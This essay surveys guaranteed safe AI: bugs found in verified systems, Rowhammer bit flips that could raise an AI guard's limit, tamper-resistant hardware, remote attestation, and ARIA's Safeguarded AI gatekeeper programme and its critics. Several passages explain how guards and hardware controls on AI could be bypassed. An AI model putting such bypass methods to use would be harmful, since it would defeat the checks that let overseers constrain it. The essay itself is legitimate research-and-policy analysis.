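Gaps can remain between separately verified parts of a system. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents a verified driver (the software that connects a computer to a device) and a verified compiler for it, but no theorem yet connects the two results. The driver runs on seL4 through a support library, and nobody has yet verified that the individual seL4 calls this library makes do what the library needs.

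Many small devices run much less thoroughly checked software. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) collected 152 publicly reported memory-safety defects from four operating systems for such devices, 69 of them in Zephyr.

### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

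- Eleven were in the *shim layer*, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12. The comparison is only rough because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users.

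One bug in Verdi's shim let a client hide a second command in a single request. When reading messages, the shim treated spaces and line breaks as separators between commands, even when they were part of the client's data. If an AI's guard had this bug, it might carry out a second action that it hadn't checked.

Another bug crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. A function called itself once for each record that a lagging server had missed, and it ran out of memory when more than 500,000 were missing. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

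If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed verification, even one containing a plainly false claim. The prover in the distributed version did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. The fault was in the program that read the prover's output, unlike the fault in Lean's checker.

IronFleet's specification also didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. The researchers disabled the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug.

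Most of these faults were in interface code, which is typically a few hundred lines per system, so testing for them is practical. The researchers built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 faults. They didn't look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so the study can't show how often those layers fail.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. The researchers generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

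CompCert's first six wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which nobody had verified at the time. In one, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1 because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative. A safety check that compares a reading with a limit could fail in the same way.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers such as −44,432, which don't fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error.

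Yang and colleagues searched for wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle section using about six years of processor time and found none, although every other compiler they tested had such bugs in its middle section. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

Newer evidence is more limited but agrees with the older findings. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that fuzzing lean-zip, the verified compression program, found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the verified code.

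Companies and their critics can disagree about whether a bug counts against the proof. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified software. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, a claim Symbolic Software disputes. Users whose messages leak are harmed in much the same way whichever part of the library was at fault.

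Verification can also find bugs in these outer layers. In *Federated Formal Verification* (2026), a model checker found three bugs in libraries that read web requests and JSON, a text format that AI agents often use for tool calls. Fuzzing and memory-error detectors had missed all three.

### When memory changes by itself

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Attackers can do this deliberately, using a technique called Rowhammer.

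Suppose the guard stores its limit of 100 in eight bits, as 01100100. If the first bit flips, the number becomes 11100100, or 228. At a level of 95, the guard for the slow valve should allow an inflow of at most 4 units a minute, but it would now allow 68.

The program still follows its rule, and the proof is still correct for memory that keeps its contents. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the guard's data. Running a program that repeatedly reads its own memory may be enough, so the attack can succeed even if the operating system enforces its access rules perfectly.

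*Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 article by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro with the same title as Tegmark's talk, led to a discussion of such faults, in which Omohundro wrote that attackers had found ways around existing defences. He suggested modelling the physics of the memory chip, proving which patterns of memory reads are dangerous, and translating programs into versions that avoid them. A simpler precaution for something as small as the tank's guard is to run it on a separate computer, so that none of the AI's memory is next to the guard's.

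Processors have flaws too. Chip companies have long used formal methods, and Intel funded academic work on them in the 1990s after its Pentium chip made division errors. But Omohundro notes that this work has mostly covered digital logic rather than physical attacks. He also mentions Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006 that could let an attacker infect a machine almost permanently.

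AI chips can return wrong numbers without any attack. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a test of 87,840 AI models on five kinds of chip. Outputs differed from those on an NVIDIA chip for 0.2% of the models on an AMD chip and 14.1% on an Apple chip, with no error message. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training the language model Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips to silent data corruption.

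A guard that handles every possible output from a neural network also handles outputs corrupted by a faulty chip, as long as the guard itself runs correctly. A proof about the network's arithmetic is more fragile, because the chip's arithmetic may differ slightly from what the verifier assumed.

### Hardware with its own guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs down to the level of physics. They call a device *provably compliant hardware* if it provably meets a formal specification. One example is a graphics chip that runs a program only if it comes with a valid safety proof. Software running on the chip would be unable to override this restriction. The hardware would also control changes to its own rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

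The proof about the chip would need a model of its physics and a proved limit on how far the real chip can depart from that model. The argument that physicists already know the relevant laws doesn't provide such a limit. Tegmark and Omohundro list the whole framework as an open problem and call for ways to inspect a finished chip. They mention a hidden capacitor that gradually charges when a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's design would miss a capacitor added in the factory.

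*Tamper detection* deals with people who open or disturb a device. Suppose the valve accepts only commands signed with a secret key, and the guard's computer holds that key in a sealed case. Sensors in the case monitor conditions such as temperature, pressure, radiation and magnetic fields. If a reading suggests an attack, the computer erases the key, a step known as *zeroisation*. The valve then ignores any commands the attacker sends from that computer.

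This protection lets vandals disable the guard by triggering the sensors. The valve therefore needs to respond safely when commands stop, such as by closing itself. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the problem and suggest making the network able to withstand the loss of individual devices.

They also propose several limits on where, when and how AI can run:

- A program could carry an expiry date, which the hardware enforces with a protected clock.
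- A chip could work only in permitted places, according to a protected satellite receiver.
- A chip could need a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could slow an AI down by issuing fewer of them, or stop it by issuing none.
- A machine could refuse certain outputs, like a DNA synthesiser that cannot make listed pathogens.

Each limit depends on its own set of trusted components, and an attacker can target these. For example, someone with a transmitter can fake satellite signals, and anyone who steals the regulator's signing key can issue tokens.

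Some of the components already exist. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its chips that stores keys, and to similar features from Intel. Devices can also erase keys when their sensors detect certain kinds of tampering. In 2026 the proof that these protections hold against every attack that physics allows is still a proposal. So are the graphics chip that runs only proved programs and the provable limits on place, time and tokens.

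### Checking software from a distance

A proof about a program is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether a distant computer is running that program. *Remote attestation* addresses this problem, and the Airlock relies on it. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) cites work from as early as 2004 on the main components of remote attestation, including *trusted platform modules*, which are security chips that store keys and record the software a computer has loaded.

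The record consists of *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint. Before each program starts, the computer calculates its hash and the security chip updates the record:

new record = hash(old record, hash(program))

Software can add to the record but cannot remove an entry without restarting the computer. To check the computer, the customer sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The customer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with the expected one. The random number prevents the computer from reusing an old answer.

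A successful check shows that a chip with a genuine key recorded the loading of that exact software. It doesn't show that the software is safe, so the customer also needs a proof about the same machine code. It also doesn't detect changes made after loading, because the record stays the same even if a Rowhammer attack changes the guard's limit an hour later. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any record.

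Protected computing also depends on complicated software. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) applied two model checkers to parts of the software that manages protected programs on Arm processors, and one reported failures the other had not.

Dickson argues that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot know whether a safety proof matches the system at the other end. Attestation largely solves this problem for software, if the customer trusts the chip and its manufacturer. Dickson also argues that nobody can easily confirm that a machine's wires and transistors match the ones in the proof, and attestation doesn't solve that. He expects such guarantees to need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which would create its own security risks.

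### The lander and the attacker

Dickson's Mars lander is the clearest example of what a software proof leaves out. The software check didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. Dickson concludes that people should expect estimates for physical systems, not guarantees.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that estimates are not enough once attackers have capable AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. They argue that if a device has no safety proof, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may well find it. Omohundro considers flaws like Sinkclose unacceptable when attackers have such AI.

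This is a good argument for wanting verified hardware, but it doesn't show that anyone can build it. The theorem applies to a formal description of the device, and the usual description leaves out the physics that Rowhammer exploits, so a device with a valid proof can still be open to attack.

Dickson's lander example is also limited to accidental failures, where removing software faults removes only their share of the risk. A remote attacker may have no way in except through software, so proving that software correct could prevent most of the attacks they can try, even if the hardware has no proof. The HACMS tests support this, because they excluded physical access and the attackers still took over the unverified vehicles.

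I think Dickson is right that nobody can yet guarantee a physical outcome, and the proponents are right that capable attackers make verification more valuable. But the proponents' answer for hardware depends on work that has barely begun. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's article estimated that the full plan would take five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Omohundro expects AI to do most of the work, but the commenter replied that people would still have to change their habits and replace physical infrastructure.

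Software verification is advancing much faster. In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

As a modest test for hardware, the article proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Even this proof needs a careful definition of picking, since an attacker might use an electronic key that changes its shape. Goldhaber bet Hatfield-Dodds $1,000 against $10,000 that someone would produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. He later put his chances of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

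## The British Safeguarded AI programme and the dispute over priorities

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to fund work on the whole guaranteed safe AI design. The programme runs until the end of 2027, with David Dalrymple as its director at launch.

### The gatekeeper that ARIA set out to build

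ARIA divided the programme into three parts. Researchers would make tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI*.

The aim was a new way of giving people access to powerful AI. With a chat service, customers can ask for anything and the AI can answer with anything. With ARIA's *gatekeeper*, an electricity company might get help with its grid like this:

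- Engineers write a model of the grid and a specification of the acceptable risk, with some help from AI.
- A powerful AI designs a controller for the grid and proves that it meets the specification in that model.
- A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.
- If the proof passes, the controller runs the grid, alongside a monitor and a backup controller.

The powerful AI never acts on the grid directly. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is:

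P(harm | plan) − P(harm | do nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose a storm gives the grid a 3% chance of a blackout tonight if nobody intervenes. An absolute limit of 1% would rule out a plan that lowers the chance to 2%, but the relative limit would allow it. The engineers still have to define "doing nothing". If it means that nobody adjusts the generators, a blackout may be almost certain, and nearly any plan would pass. A stricter definition would compare the plan with what the existing controller would do.

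### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose who would get the £18 million. It had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme.

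Dalrymple's reason was that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He predicted that many of the skills the gatekeeper needed would soon appear in commercial models anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. His forecast has held up well for writing proofs. Less than a year later, Claude proved security properties of 123 existing libraries.

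The second reason in Ammann's thesis is that countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. The original programme was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, also reports that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can't stop an attacker who has access to an equally capable model without one. ARIA therefore decided to protect what such an attacker would target.

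Faster progress helps guaranteed safe AI by making proofs easier to produce. The lack of agreement removes much of the original case for the approach, because a gatekeeper reduces the danger from powerful AI only if the dangerous models are behind it. Neither reason is evidence about whether the gatekeeper would have worked, since ARIA stopped before anyone had built the AI part.

Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, replaced him as director. ARIA says the core mission of building a mathematical toolkit hasn't changed.

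### What the money pays for now

The toolkit is now the larger of the programme's two parts. Its theory projects are designing a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA lists 22 *Safeguarded AI* theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the language.

Other teams are building a database that accepts a claim only if it comes with a valid proof. Ammann wants the database to let many AI agents work in parallel and to check new claims without rechecking everything already stored. Further projects study how people can review the agents' work and who should decide which risks are acceptable.

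The second part, applications, now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped its second round of funding for physical systems such as grids, but let first-round projects finish. One of these, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled supply chains mathematically and picked out promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but it isn't yet evidence that a gatekeeper can run a supply chain.

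In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes three to six "Blue Teams" with about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent "Red Team" with £2–3 million. Work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for a week, and the Blue Team reviews the results and chooses its next target in the last week. The Red Team can watch the work throughout, so it has time to prepare.

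One suggested target is an SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a remote computer. An attacker can send it any bytes, so the proof must show that no sequence of bytes gives unauthorised access. Such a proof resembles those about AI agents that cover every action an agent could request. Dalrymple's favourite target was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once had dedicated wires but now run over the internet.

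ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. An attack over a network has to consist of bits, so engineers can in principle describe every possible input and prove that none causes forbidden behaviour. Ammann adds in her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that AI that finds bugs helps attackers about as much as defenders, who also need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

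The work is urgent. In December 2026, two OpenAI models solved the hardest cyberattack test that Britain's AI Security Institute had designed so far, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Models Crack ‘Hardest’ UK Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

ARIA's argument leaves out phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. The European Commission put that cost at £5 trillion for 2020, so preventing all of these attacks would save £1.5–2 trillion a year on those figures. A few verified components would prevent only a small part of that loss.

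ARIA planned to notify the first teams by the end of July 2026 and to start work in September. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". Further Blue Teams can still apply, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the latest cut-off. There are no published Red Team results yet to judge the new plan by.

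### Would threat modelling be a better use of the effort?

Hatfield-Dodds's alternative is *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong. For an AI that runs a power grid, the list of threats might include a bad command, a false sensor reading and a stolen password. If a stolen password were the most likely cause of a blackout, the company should fix its logins before paying for a proof about the controller.

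This is sensible advice about where to start, but people can list only the threats they think of, whereas a proof also covers unforeseen actions, within the limits of its model. In practice the two methods work together. ARIA requires each Blue Team to state a threat model and pays the Red Team to look for attacks that the threat model leaves out.

Hatfield-Dodds's disagreement is narrower than the title of his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, suggests. He attended the workshop where researchers drafted "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", and they offered to make him a co-author. In the talk, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he disputes how much its advocates promise.

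In a comment on Ammann's article, he accuses them of changing the subject by discussing closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but arguing for its importance by discussing the most capable AI, which people mostly use in open domains such as ordinary language. He also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

Ammann partly answers the first charge in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wants to contain, and still get useful work from, an AI that could help people cause large-scale harm but couldn't discover new laws of physics. A very capable AI could be kept behind a gate and used only to design grid controllers, which would make the domain narrow even though the AI was not. But this wouldn't protect anyone if the same company also sold the AI as a chatbot.

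On the demonstration, another commenter replied that the field was young and that ARIA's projects would serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the projects that would have tested the full design most directly. Its cybersecurity projects could show that AI makes verified software practical, which Hatfield-Dodds already welcomes, but they would provide little evidence about whether engineers can write a trustworthy world model of a grid.

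### Ammann's case for investing anyway

Ammann argues for a portfolio that offers the best available protection whenever dangerous AI arrives. She thinks guaranteed safe AI deserves a serious share of the funding, but she doesn't claim it will solve every problem.

She argues, in part, that verified software and hardware would protect power, water and transport even if nobody built a gatekeeper. A commenter objected that better software security is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so an AI that its developer controls carefully could be taken by someone less careful. The second commenter has the better argument. ARIA lists the software that runs AI models among its targets, partly to prevent such thefts.

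She also expects the costs to fall with reuse. Suppose an electricity company spends £3 million on a model and specification of its grid. It can reuse them with each new AI system, because the proof concerns the controller and the grid rather than the AI that designed the controller. If it uses them with ten systems, the cost is £300,000 for each. The saving is smaller if the grid changes often, since each new power station or cable means revising the model.

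Finally, rivals could check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Two countries might agree to limit the computing power used to train an AI. Each could then use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that it had kept to the limit while hiding how it trained its model. An agreement that relied on red-teaming would require them to share far more. But the countries would still need hardware that reliably records the computation, and they would have to want an agreement, which ARIA's change of course suggests is hard to achieve.

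### What a wider group of researchers thought feasible

The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in April 2025 with participants from 11 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes. The group wasn't hostile to guaranteed safe AI, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped plan the document and Dalrymple contributed to it.

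Song and colleagues list safety guarantees as one of many research areas in a strategy with several layers of defence. They recommend work on turning what a network has learned into verified code, on world models with formal guarantees, and on building systems from verified parts, starting with the hardware. They say such world models "remain challenging to construct". They also note that guaranteeing only some parts of a system would leave people with less to control.

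As described earlier, they thought that proofs couldn't yet give strong assurance about the most advanced AI but could cover AI-written code. Later results strongly support the claim about AI-written code. On a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, which ARIA cites, existing language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Anthropic and its partner then moved from benchmark tasks to widely used libraries.

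None of this overturns the first half, because those proofs are about programs rather than the models that wrote them. In June 2026 the American standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. NIST says the proof supports a move to continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Ammann's design already includes a monitor, so the result is compatible with using proofs, as long as developers don't rely on a single proof forever.

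### How much AI work could go through a gate?

Nobody has published a good estimate of the share of valuable AI work that could run behind a gatekeeper. Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket. She can usually write that method down as a program, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother. Work is much easier to run behind a gatekeeper when its method can be written down.

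Grid management, scheduling and much programming therefore look suitable, but conversation, teaching and most advice do not. Ammann herself rules out chatbots. If the gate also requires a proof that each answer is the only correct one, most programming is unsuitable too.

Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage. ARIA looks for fields where a mature application could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ten such applications would be worth a few billion pounds a year, easily enough to repay the programme but a small part of what companies hope to earn from AI. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at many tasks, and someone would still have to manage the risks of using it for them.

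He also doubts that people would keep to the safer kind of AI. If a company offers an AI that only answers questions, a customer can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it which action a robot should take next and send the answer to the robot. A gate in front of the robot would still check each action, but only if the customer chose to install one.

Omohundro replies that governments could regulate powerful AI if it needed enormous data centres. He concedes that small models, perhaps even ones that run on a phone, may soon be able to do harm. He therefore wants to secure the infrastructure that AI could attack, which is close to what ARIA decided to do.

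### Whether developers would accept the cost

A gate costs money and makes an AI less useful. ARIA expects a Blue Team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. Over about eight cycles, that comes to up to £1.6 million, or roughly half the grant. A large company could easily afford this for a component that millions of people use, but not for every small application.

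The loss of usefulness may matter more. CaMeL made every model in the tests described earlier less useful, and it doesn't even require proofs. A developer that voluntarily accepted such a loss could lose customers to one that didn't. Adoption is more likely where failure is very expensive or a regulator already demands evidence of safety, as in aviation.

There are some signs of commercial interest. Knight (2026) reports in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* that Amazon's chief security officer has promoted AWS Greenlight, a product that uses mathematical proofs to check how AI agents behave. Since Amazon is describing its own product, this shows that it expects demand, not that the product prevents harm.

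Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will adopt ARIA's tools for training, since they need hard new tasks for their models and a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He may well be right, but a company could use the tools to train a more capable model and then sell it without any gate.
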